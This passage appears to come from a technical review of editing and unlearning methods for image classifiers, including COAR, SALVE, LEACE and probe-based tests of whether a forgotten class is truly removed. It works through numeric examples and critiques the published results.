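A sum is a crude model of a network with dozens of layers, so Shah and colleagues tested it on new random sets of filters. For the ResNet-50, the predicted and actual margins had an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 when they estimated each filter's effect by switching off only that filter. Squaring these correlations gives 0.42 and 0.12, so the sum accounts for less than half of the variation but much more than the single-filter estimates do. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.74 with 10% of the filters off, as in the fitting, and 0.68 with 15% off.

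Turning off random sets of filters only partly solves the problem of substitutes, as the church example shows. Suppose one filter detects towers and another stained glass, each is off in 5% of trials, and the margin equals the larger of the two features. With the tower filter on, the margin is always 1. With it off, the margin is 1 unless the glass filter is off too, so the average is 0.95. COAR therefore gives each filter a weight of 0.05, whereas turning off one filter alone gives 0. COAR detects that both filters matter but predicts a loss of 0.10 if both are off, when the true loss is 1. A sum of separate contributions can't represent two features when each matters only if the other is missing.

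COAR also makes it less safe to assume that the later layers can handle the edited state. Switching off 5% of the ResNet-50 disables 1,136 filters, and each estimate describes a filter's effect in that damaged network, which may differ from its effect in the intact one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that setting weights to zero systematically shifts the activations rather than "removing" a part. They also got accurate predictions with a gentler method that scales activations down.

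### Five repairs by deletion

To edit a network, Shah and colleagues compare each filter's weights on target pictures, whose margins should change, with its weights on reference pictures, whose margins should not. With $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ as the mean and variance of $w_i$ over each set and $n$ as the number of pictures in it, the score is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(\text{target}) - \mu_i(\text{reference})}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(\text{target})/n_{\text{target}} + \sigma_i^2(\text{reference})/n_{\text{reference}}}}.$$

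This score is an ordinary t-statistic. Filters with very negative scores hurt the target pictures in particular, so switching them off should correct those pictures. Switching off the filters with the highest scores is meant to make the network forget a class. Shah and colleagues tried this on five tasks, using two datasets for one of them.

| Task | Parts switched off | Accuracy on the targeted pictures | Effect on others |
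|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one photo of a ballpoint pen labelled "keyboard" | 3 of 22,720 | Corrected | Average margin unchanged |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Help the worst group in Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | 64% to 83% | Average accuracy preserved |
| Help the worst group in CelebA | 26 of 22,720 | 47% to 85% | Test accuracy 5% lower |
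| Ignore a blue square planted in CIFAR-10 airplane photos | 25 of 2,306 | 37% to 84% | At most 1% change without the square |
| Make CLIP ignore typed words | 300, or 0.4% | 51% to 89% | Accuracy without words preserved |

The CLIP edit worked on photographed words as well as typed ones, raising accuracy on the photographs from 54% to 86%. None of the edits involved training, and most needed few pictures: 20 from each group for Waterbirds and CelebA, 15 pairs for CLIP, and ten for the blue square.

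These repairs are impressive for a method that can only delete, but they vary in how well they show what the networks depended on. All of them are output edits, because the margin refers to the correct class, so the best evidence comes from pictures that differ only in the concept, as in the blue square test. Half of the airplane training photos contained the square, and adding it to test pictures lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. Deleting 25 filters raised the correlation between a picture's margins with and without the square from 0.41 to 0.92. The network had been using those filters to respond to the square, and nothing else in it replaced most of their effect.

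The ballpoint pen example is much weaker evidence. With 22,720 filters to choose from, it is nearly always possible to find a few whose editing corrects a single picture. Shah and colleagues were able to correct every misclassified picture in the ImageNet validation set this way, one at a time, with a median loss of overall accuracy of at most 0.2%. Correcting one picture is therefore little evidence that the chosen filters have anything to do with pens. A better hint is that the other pictures whose margins changed most also showed pen-like objects, though this rests on looking at examples.

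### Features learned by a sparse autoencoder

One filter may respond to several unrelated things, and one concept may involve many filters. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. It takes the activations $x$ of a layer, turns them into a list of feature values $Z$ with one matrix, and reconstructs the activations as $\hat x$ with another matrix $D$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_l |Z_l|.$$

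The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features for each picture. Column $l$ of $D$ gives the direction in which feature $l$ moves the activations. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so a person has to look at the pictures that activate a feature and decide what it represents.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained such autoencoders on the last features of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer and used them to edit the head. Let $c_j$ be the entry of $D$ that says how much the chosen feature contributes to activation $j$. To suppress the feature with strength $\alpha$, the edit changes the head's weights to

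$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1 - \alpha|c_j|)$$

for every class $i$. To enhance the feature, it uses a plus sign instead.

Most of the tests used Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Suppressing the feature most strongly tied to churches lowered accuracy on "church" to nearly zero but hardly affected the other nine classes. In a photo of a church and a golf ball, the same edit changed the prediction from "church" to "golf ball".

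That result is less informative than it looks, because an output edit that specifies "anything but church" passes the same test. Flovik obtained much the same outcome with a rank-one edit that makes the head give one church photo a very low "church" logit, with no learned feature involved. The autoencoder also takes its input from the last layer of a network fine-tuned on only ten classes. A feature there that responds to one class may encode little more than the class itself, so suppressing it may show only that the "church" logit depends on evidence for churches.

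Photos of both churches and petrol pumps activate Flovik's "tower" feature. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy on "petrol pump", left "church" almost unchanged and slightly raised accuracy on "chain saw". Enhancing it raised accuracy on "petrol pump" and slightly lowered accuracy on "chain saw". Flovik concludes that the network needs the feature to recognise old, column-shaped petrol pumps, but can recognise churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass. Flovik also concludes that the network has learned to treat towers as evidence against chain saws.

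The petrol pump result supports the first conclusion fairly well, since reversing the sign of the edit reverses the effect. The second conclusion is plausible but untested. A class can also remain the top prediction after an edit because its logit started far above the others. If steeples and stained glass are substitutes for the tower feature, suppressing all three together should impair classification much more than the sum of their separate effects.

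The chain saw result could have a more ordinary explanation. Before the edit, the classifier may have narrowly favored "petrol pump" over "chain saw" on a few photos of chain saws. Suppressing towers lowers the "petrol pump" logit, so the classifier would then label those photos "chain saw" even if the "chain saw" logit didn't change. Enhancing towers would have the opposite effect. Recording the "chain saw" logit before and after each edit would show which explanation is right.

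SALVE's edits may also affect features other than the chosen one. Multiplying the weights on activation $j$ by a factor has the same effect on the logits as multiplying the whole activation, including the part that comes from other features. Suppose a picture has the activations (2, 1), where the tower feature contributes (1, 0.2) and the rest of the building contributes (1, 0.8). Removing the tower should leave (1, 0.8). With $\alpha = 1$, the edit in effect leaves (0, 0.8), which also removes the rest of the building's contribution to the first activation.

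### The critical suppression threshold

Flovik proposes to measure how much a class relies on a feature by how strongly one has to suppress it. Leaving out the class's constant, its logit at strength $\alpha$ is

$$z_i(\alpha) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1-\alpha|c_j|)\,x_j,$$

and the critical suppression threshold is the smallest $\alpha$ at which this reaches zero. While all the factors are still positive, the logit falls in a straight line:

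$$z_i(\alpha) = z_i - \alpha R_i, \qquad R_i = \sum_j |c_j|\,w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \text{so} \quad \alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{z_i}{R_i}.$$

The picture above has activations (2, 1) and contributions (1, 0.2). If the class has weights (1, 1), the logit is 3 and $R$ is 2.2, so the linear estimate is 1.36. But the first factor reaches zero at $\alpha = 1$ and stays there. After that, the logit is $1 - 0.2\alpha$, which reaches zero at $\alpha = 5$. The estimate is far too low because it is calculated as if the first term kept falling below zero.

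Flovik calls the estimate a lower bound, but it can exceed the true threshold when some weights are negative. For example, with activations (1, 1), weights (2, −1) and contributions (0.6, 1), the estimate is 5 and the true threshold is 1.67.

More seriously, the exact threshold can be unrelated to how much the class relies on the feature. If every term in the sum is positive, the logit reaches zero only when every factor does, which happens at 1 divided by the smallest contribution. In the first example, the threshold would be 5 for any positive weights and activations. In a real head, negative terms usually bring the logit to zero sooner. In Flovik's ResNet-18, most factors were still positive at the threshold, and the linear estimate was close to the exact value. In the vision transformer, many factors had already reached zero, so the edit had deleted whole activations instead of suppressing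 only one feature.

A prediction changes well before the logit reaches zero. Suppose a rival class in the first example has the weights (0, 2) and a logit of 2. Suppression lowers both logits, and the rival's becomes the higher one at $\alpha = 0.56$. Flovik also reports the strength at which accuracy on a class falls to 50%, which reflects these earlier changes in prediction. That figure is more useful than the threshold to an owner who wants to know how easily a class fails, though it depends on the rival classes as well as on the feature.

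The result depended more on the network's training than on the autoencoder's random start. Ten autoencoders with different random starts learned different lists of features, but suppressing the main church feature from each gave nearly the same accuracy curve. Flovik also fine-tuned several ResNet-18 networks and found that with batches of 8 to 16 pictures, suppression could bring accuracy close to zero for every class. With batches of 64 to 128, it worked fully for only some classes, and a few recovered at higher suppression strengths. Flovik suggests that large batches lead to more entangled features, which share activations and are therefore hard to edit separately, but the experiments do not test this directly. They do show that a class's reliance on a feature is specific to one trained network and may change if the owner retrains it.

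Features also overlapped more on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, where one feature responded to babies, boys and girls. Suppressing the main feature for aquarium fish still lowered accuracy on that class, but strong suppression affected other classes too. Adding a fixed vector to the activations along the same feature gave almost the same pattern, so the overlap probably comes from the autoencoder's features and not from the way SALVE edits the weights.

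### Other edits with sparse autoencoders

The class predicted after an edit can show more about what a classifier depends on than a drop in class accuracy, which shows only that predictions got worse. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature in a photo of a tropical kingbird changed the prediction to gray kingbird, a similar species with a gray chest. Suppressing a feature for dark chest markings changed the prediction from Canada warbler to Wilson warbler, which has no such markings, and suppressing "red feathers" changed it from purple finch to field sparrow. General damage to the activations would be unlikely to change all three predictions to species that lack exactly the suppressed trait. However, these are chosen examples, and a classifier's second guess is often a closely related species anyway.

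A larger test would compare the chosen feature with others. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two suitable controls for a convolutional network. One suppresses a random feature instead of the chosen one, which shows how much any deletion disturbs the network. The other passes the activations through the autoencoder without suppressing anything, because the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction can change predictions by itself. The study suppresses a feature either at its strongest position or at all 49 positions of the grid, and it records logits and margins as well as predicted classes. Margins can reveal a contribution too small to change the prediction, which helps with the problem of substitutes.

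*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests whether a feature found in one picture matters in others. The method traced a network's prediction for a photo of a freight car back to the features behind it, one of which responded to graffiti. Deleting that feature reduced the network's confusion of graffiti with freight cars in other pictures nearly as well as SpuFix did, so the feature mattered beyond the original photo.

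The tracing method looks for features that affect the prediction. Many others pick features by when they are active. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) splits the training pictures into those with the unwanted concept, $D_A$, and those without it, $D_{\bar A}$. In each layer, it selects every feature $j$ whose average activation is higher by more than a threshold:

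$$\text{mean of } f_j \text{ over } D_A \;>\; \text{mean of } f_j \text{ over } D_{\bar A} + \tau.$$

It then sets these features to zero, one layer at a time, and searches for the value of $\tau$ that helps the worst group without harming the others too much. As with the snow direction at the start, the selected features reflect any other difference between the two sets of pictures as well as the concept.

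A feature can also be active whenever the concept appears and still have no influence on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives an example from a language model. Deleting the feature that a standard score ranked first barely changed the probability of the answer "Turkish". Deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although it changed the activations only a quarter as much. The same can happen in a classifier, because the features in the last layer can change in many directions without changing any logit. So a feature's activity can suggest what to delete, but only deleting the feature tests whether the network uses it.

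A classifier may not depend on the shortcut that an edit is meant to remove. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) scores how well deleting features removes a shortcut, but omits this score for images because the three vision networks it tested hardly seemed to use the background in Waterbirds. If an edit changes nothing in such a network, that is not evidence that the edit is good or bad. The network's owner should first check that the unedited network makes the mistakes she is trying to explain.

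### Locating a feature and choosing where to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a network stores a fact helps in choosing where to edit it. They used GPT-J, a language model, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly, such as the country in which Paris lies.

They located facts with causal tracing. They added random noise to the name "Paris", which made the model lose the answer, then copied a few neighbouring layers' activations from the noise-free run back in and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. If it returned fully, those layers carried the fact. Separately, they used the rank-one method ROME to replace each fact with a false one in different layers, and measured how well each edit worked.

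The tracing result was almost unrelated to how well an edit worked. The correlation was −0.13 in layer 6, where such edits are usually made, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the point a little. The edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, measures and models. The high success rates are also evidence against using successful edits to infer where a fact is stored, because an edit can overwrite a fact in a layer that does not seem to store it.

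Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a model represents what was edited. In a language model with 1,024 attention heads, they chose the 16 whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding the average difference in activations between true and false answers at these heads made the model more truthful. Doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

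Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit at each set of heads, and the chosen heads no longer did much better than random ones. They also tested 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of these heads worked as well as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads, and none of the five was particularly good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour.

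Their result applies most directly to edits that add something. Training can make a head push the model towards true answers whether or not it did so before, just as an output edit can make a classifier output "bus" without fixing how it responds to snow. A deletion adds no new behaviour of its own. If switching off 25 filters stops a classifier from responding to a blue square, those filters were contributing to the response, provided that switching off 25 random filters does not have the same effect. Even then, the filters may only pass on information about a square that the network detects elsewhere.

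Shah and colleagues cite their five repairs as evidence that locating does help with editing. Their results conflict less with those of Hase and colleagues than this suggests. COAR predicts the effect of switching parts off, which is also how the edits work. Causal tracing measures the effect of restoring a right answer, whereas ROME writes in a wrong one. When Hase and colleagues matched the editing task to the tracing, by disturbing the name and making the right answer the goal, the tracing results were related to editing success, although the choice of layer still predicted success much better. Locating seems to help with editing to the extent that the measurement resembles the edit.

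Nobody appears to have repeated Hase and colleagues' comparison on an image classifier, picture by picture. Yang and colleagues searched for the best layers to edit in a vision transformer by fine-tuning groups of layers in turn, which finds good layers without predicting them first. The closest test is the automatic layer choice for rank-one edits by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues. It usually picked the best layer, which fits this pattern because its measurement closely resembles the edit. Wang and Veitch's experiment could easily be adapted by retraining 25 random filters on the same ten pairs of pictures with and without the blue square. If that worked as well as deleting the 25 filters that COAR selected, repairing the network would not require finding the filters that respond to the square.

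## Whether a concept has been removed or only hidden

A classifier that no longer responds to a blue square may still detect it, and further training might restore the response. "Removed" can mean at least three things:

1. The classifier never predicts a certain class.
2. No linear classifier can tell from the features whether the picture shows the concept.
3. No classifier of any kind can tell, because the features have the same distribution with the concept as without it.

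Kim and Do's tests of forgetting measured only whether the classifier still predicted the class.

Suppose a classifier's head takes two features, (bus shape, plough blade), and has weights (2, 0) for "bus" and (0, 2) for "snowplow", with constants of zero. A bus has features (1, 0) and a snowplow (0, 1), so the correct class scores 2 and the other scores 0. Lowering the "snowplow" constant by 5 changes a snowplow's scores to 0 for "bus" and −3 for "snowplow". Accuracy on snowplows falls from 100% to 0%, but the backbone still outputs (0, 1) for them. Now suppose someone replaces the head with one whose weights are all zero and trains it for a single step of size 1 on one labelled picture of each class. A snowplow then scores 0.5 for "snowplow" and −0.5 for "bus".

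Snowplows would also remain identifiable if the blade feature were deleted. Their features would be (0, 0), and a new head could learn that anything without a bus shape is a snowplow.

### Testing what is left

The usual test is a linear probe. The tester freezes the backbone, trains a new linear classifier on its features with labelled pictures, and measures how well it recognises the concept. If the concept is one of the network's own classes, this amounts to retraining the head. A nonlinear probe replaces the linear classifier with a small network and can find information that a linear one misses. In a relearning test, the tester lets more weights change and counts how many pictures or passes through the data the network needs before it recognises the class again.

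The choice of images matters as much as the choice of probe. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) includes a test that retrains the head only on the remaining classes. Such a head should never predict the missing class, even if the features still represent it clearly, because none of the training images are labeled with that class.

A successful probe proves that the information is there, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence that it is gone, since a different probe or more training might have succeeded. For linear classifiers, however, theory can settle the question.

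### When no linear classifier can read a concept

*LEACE* (2023) proves that the best linear classifier for a concept does no better than a constant guess if and only if the average features are the same with and without the concept. "Better" here means a lower convex loss, such as cross-entropy.

One half of the proof uses the convexity of the loss, which implies that the average loss over a group of pictures is at least the loss of the group's average prediction. A linear classifier's average prediction for a group is its prediction for the group's average features. If both groups have the same average features, the classifier's average prediction is the same for both, so making that one prediction for every picture does at least as well as using the classifier.

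For the other half, take a classifier that ignores the features and gives every picture a probability $q$ of showing snow, where $q$ is the share of snowy pictures. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average features with and without snow, the gradient of the average cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights for "snow" is

$$q(q-1)\mu_1 + (1-q)q\,\mu_0 = -q(1-q)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Unless the averages are equal, a small step along their difference lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not optimal.

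To erase a concept, one therefore has to make the averages equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest expected squared change to the features. Let $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, let $\mu$ be the average over all pictures, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the features, which records how they vary together. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the method for a yes-or-no concept reduces to

$$r(f) = f - \frac{(\Sigma^{-1}\delta)\cdot(f-\mu)}{(\Sigma^{-1}\delta)\cdot\delta}\;\delta.$$

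The vector $\delta$ is the pattern vector that Pahde and colleagues recommend, and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ points along the separating vector from their least-squares problem. LEACE uses the separating vector to measure how much snow there is and the pattern vector to subtract it, while ordinary projection uses one vector for both.

This can avoid the damage that projection did to the ambulance earlier. Snow moved the features "snow" and "white paint" by (4, 3), while the ambulance's paint raised only the second. If snow and paint vary independently across the pictures, the measuring vector, scaled to give 1 for (4, 3), is (0.25, 0), so the paint feature doesn't affect the measurement. The ambulance now ends up at (1, 6) with or without snow, apart from a shift that is the same for every picture, where projection gave (−1.4, 4.2). But if ambulances appear mostly in snow, $\delta$ also contains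 paint, and erasing $\delta$ removes some of the paint too.

A network may still be able to detect a concept from a feature whose average is the same with and without it. Suppose a feature is 0 in every picture without snow, and 1 or −1 equally often in pictures with snow. Both averages are 0, so training a linear probe with cross-entropy gives the feature a weight of zero. But its absolute value is always 1 with snow and 0 without, and a later layer can compute that value with two ReLU units. Even the rule "snow if the feature is above 0.5" is right for 75% of pictures if half of them show snow, because accuracy, unlike cross-entropy, is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about scores that rank pictures.

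Averages over all pictures can also be equal when the averages within a class are not. *LEACE* reports that a linear classifier could no longer predict a person's gender from BERT's representations of short biographies after gender was erased. A profession classifier had recognised some professions more reliably for one gender, and the erasure reduced the typical gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting that classifier on the erased features raised the gap to 0.158, probably because gender was still detectable within individual professions, such as nursing. Similarly, erasing snow across a whole photo collection might leave it detectable among pictures of vehicles.

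Preventing nonlinear classifiers from detecting a concept is much harder. *LEACE* conjectures that this is impossible in general without damaging the rest of the features, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Earlier methods that prevented one family of nonlinear classifiers from detecting a concept did not work well against other families.

### What a probe says about use

A probe can also succeed by using features other than the concept's own. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen with a linear probe even when the concept's features alone would give 100% accuracy. Their proof assumes that training finds the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest pictures on either side. If another feature also separates those pictures correctly, training gives it some weight because doing so widens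 the gap.

Suppose a layer has one feature for the vehicle, positive for snowplows and negative for buses, and another for snow. Snowplows appear mostly in snow, so the snow probe might learn the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The same snowplow might have features (1, 2) in snow and (1, −2) on a dry road. Projecting out the probe's direction changes these to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). A head that used only the vehicle feature classified both images correctly before the projection, but now labels the snowplow in snow a bus. The attempt to remove snow has made the head's predictions depend on it.

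Repeating such projections until no probe can detect the concept can eventually remove all the features. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on text, the method removed more of the information needed for the main task as the concept became more strongly correlated with that task, until the classifier did no better than chance.

The result also limits what probes can show about an edited image classifier. A probe that still detects "snow" may be detecting snowplows. A probe can also read information that doesn't influence the output. *LEACE* reports that probes read a word's part of speech best in BERT's earlier layers, but erasing it did the most damage in layer 11.

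### Networks that were supposed to forget a class

Researchers have applied these tests mainly to class unlearning, which tries to make a trained network behave as if its training images had never included a certain class. They can therefore compare the edited network with one retrained from scratch without that class.

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, built a real version of the snowplow example. They kept the backbone of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned only its head to imitate the original outputs with the forgotten class's logit set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds, between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of the time taken by the five published methods they compared it with. It also came closest to the retrained network on a test that uses the outputs to predict whether a picture was in the training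 set. The method did very well by the usual measures, even though the unchanged backbone kept everything it had learned about the class.

They then gave each network a new head, trained on a random 2% of the training pictures, including some of the forgotten class. The new head recognised at most 41% of the class's test pictures from the retrained network's features, but more than 82% from the features left by three published methods. One of these methods was SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most to the class.

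For a nonlinear test, they freeze the network up to layer $\ell$, reset the later layers, and train these to distinguish the forgotten class from the rest. This gives an estimate $I_\ell$ of the mutual information between the activations and the class, which is zero if the activations reveal nothing about it. Their index adds up the layers of the edited, retrained and original networks:

$$\text{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \big(I_\ell^{\text{edited}} - I_\ell^{\text{retrained}}\big)}{\sum_\ell \big(I_\ell^{\text{original}} - I_\ell^{\text{retrained}}\big)}.$$

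A score of 0 means that the network holds as much information about the forgotten classes as the retrained network does, and 1 means that it holds as much as the original. SalUn scored 0.94 on CIFAR-10 but 0.34 when it had to forget five ImageNet classes. SCRUB, which trains the network's outputs to differ from the original's on the forgotten class and match them elsewhere, scored −0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.52 on ImageNet. A method that clears this information from one network's features may therefore leave much of it in another's. The estimates also depend on how well the reset layers are trained, so even a network that scores 0 may hold more information than they detect.

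Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, trained linear probes on the full training sets. The table shows the percentage of the forgotten class's test pictures that the probes recognised. The networks themselves, except for the original, recognised at most 1.2% of these pictures.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 60.8 |
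| Retrained without the class | 77.4 | 85.2 | 46.4 |
| Trained to raise the loss on the class (NegGrad+) | 67.1 | 67.2 | 58.0 |
| Trained on random labels for the class | 92.5 | 79.0 | 58.0 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 55.6 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.0 |

The other rows should be compared with the second, because a network that has never seen a class can still provide features that identify it. Features learned for trucks and ships, for example, also help identify airplanes. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) therefore defines the forgetting gap as the unlearned network's probe accuracy minus the retrained network's. By that measure, SalUn clearly fails on CIFAR-10, with a gap of 15 points, and passes on CIFAR-100, with a gap of −7. All four methods leave a positive gap on Tiny-ImageNet.

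Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between predictions and features to a change in the head. After unlearning, the head's weights for the forgotten class no longer point towards that class's average features, though images of the class still cluster around that average. Judged by outputs, the unlearning methods worked about as well when they changed only the head as when they changed the whole network. On CIFAR-10, SalUn scored 0% on the forgotten class in both cases, and scored 93.4% on the other classes when it changed only the head and 93.2% when it changed the whole network.

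Gao and colleagues' remedy is to set each row of the head to its class's average features, which prevents the row from turning away on its own. It works with only some unlearning methods. With UNSIR, which damages the network with noise tailored to the class and then repairs it, probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.3% to 31.2%. With SalUn, probe accuracy was still 84.7%, above the retrained network's 77.4%, and the classifier still recognised 78.1% of the class it was meant to forget. These results do not fit their claim that the remedy consistently beats retraining at the feature level.

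### Relearning from five pictures

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, also probed ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Their retrained network scored 45.1%, compared with 77.4% for Gao and colleagues' network. Both probes used the whole training set, so the score depends heavily on how one trains the network and the probe. A probe accuracy therefore means little without a retrained network tested in the same way.

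They also fine-tuned the edited networks on five pictures of the forgotten class and counted how many epochs (passes through the data) it took for accuracy on that class to reach 90%.

| Method | Probe accuracy on the class | Runs that relearned it | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 45.1% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
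| POUR-D | 70.2% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD weakens weights important to the class, and POUR-D also trains the features to forget it. As expected, the class could still be detected in both networks' features, and both relearned it faster than the retrained networks did while staying fairly accurate on everything else.

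The other two methods do not fit this pattern. The network edited by Amnesiac never relearned the class, although it had the highest probe accuracy in the table. The network edited by SCRUB relearned it almost at once, but its accuracy on the other classes was 0%, so it was probably giving nearly every picture the same label. Relearning speed depends on how easily training changes the weights as well as on what the features contain, so it cannot replace a probe.

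### Comparing whole representations

In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) tested unlearning on a larger scale by removing 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared features using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two networks agree on which pictures resemble one another. Every method left the features more similar to those of the original network than to those of the retrained one, though some methods damaged the features so badly that they resembled neither.

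Part of this difference has nothing to do with forgetting, since an edited network starts from the original's weights and a retrained one does not. Yong and colleagues controlled for chance differences by training ten networks without the class. On pictures of the forgotten class, these networks typically scored between 0.78 and 0.84 when compared with one another. Compared with these ten, the original scored 0.58 on average, and the edited networks scored between 0.02 and 0.63. Random variation in training is too small to explain these lower scores.

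A different representation does not prove that the class remains. Yong and colleagues point out that features can differ along directions the classifier head ignores, and that such differences may contain no useful information about the class.

Results from removing random classes are also easy to misread, because similar classes usually remain. A network that must forget huskies but keep malamutes is likely to keep its features for both. Kim and colleagues therefore propose removing the classes closest to another task, such as those most related to a dataset of birds, and testing the features on that task.

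For a concept like snow, it is unclear what the edited network should be compared with. A network retrained without snowy pictures would still learn about white surfaces and flat light from other scenes, and a probe might well detect snow using those features.

### When hiding is enough

Hiding the snow concept is enough for an owner who releases only predictions and wants buses in snow to be labeled correctly. The network may even need the snow feature, as it did for the real snowplow.

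Hiding a concept becomes risky once someone retrains the network. If the owner corrected only the head, replacing it to handle a new list of classes removes the correction. A new head trained on the usual unbalanced pictures would rely on snow as much as the original did. An edit that makes the backbone treat snowy roads as bare ones is more likely to survive, provided no other feature still encodes snow.

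Releasing the weights gives strangers the same opportunity. How much they can recover depends on what data they have, so *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) separately measures what a probe learns from real labelled pictures and what someone can recover from the released model using only synthetic inputs. An owner worried about people who have their own pictures of the class should run the labelled test.

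A request to delete training pictures calls for a different standard. The aim is to undo the pictures' influence, and a network retrained without them meets that aim even if a probe can still recognise the class from its features 77% of the time. Requiring that a probe be unable to recognise the class would hold an edited network to a stricter standard than a retrained one.

The strictest case is sharing features that must not reveal, for example, a patient's sex. Making the groups' average features equal protects only against linear classifiers trained in the ordinary way, and a recipient could use a stronger method. Unless the owner knows exactly how the sensitive information enters the data, it is safer not to share the features.
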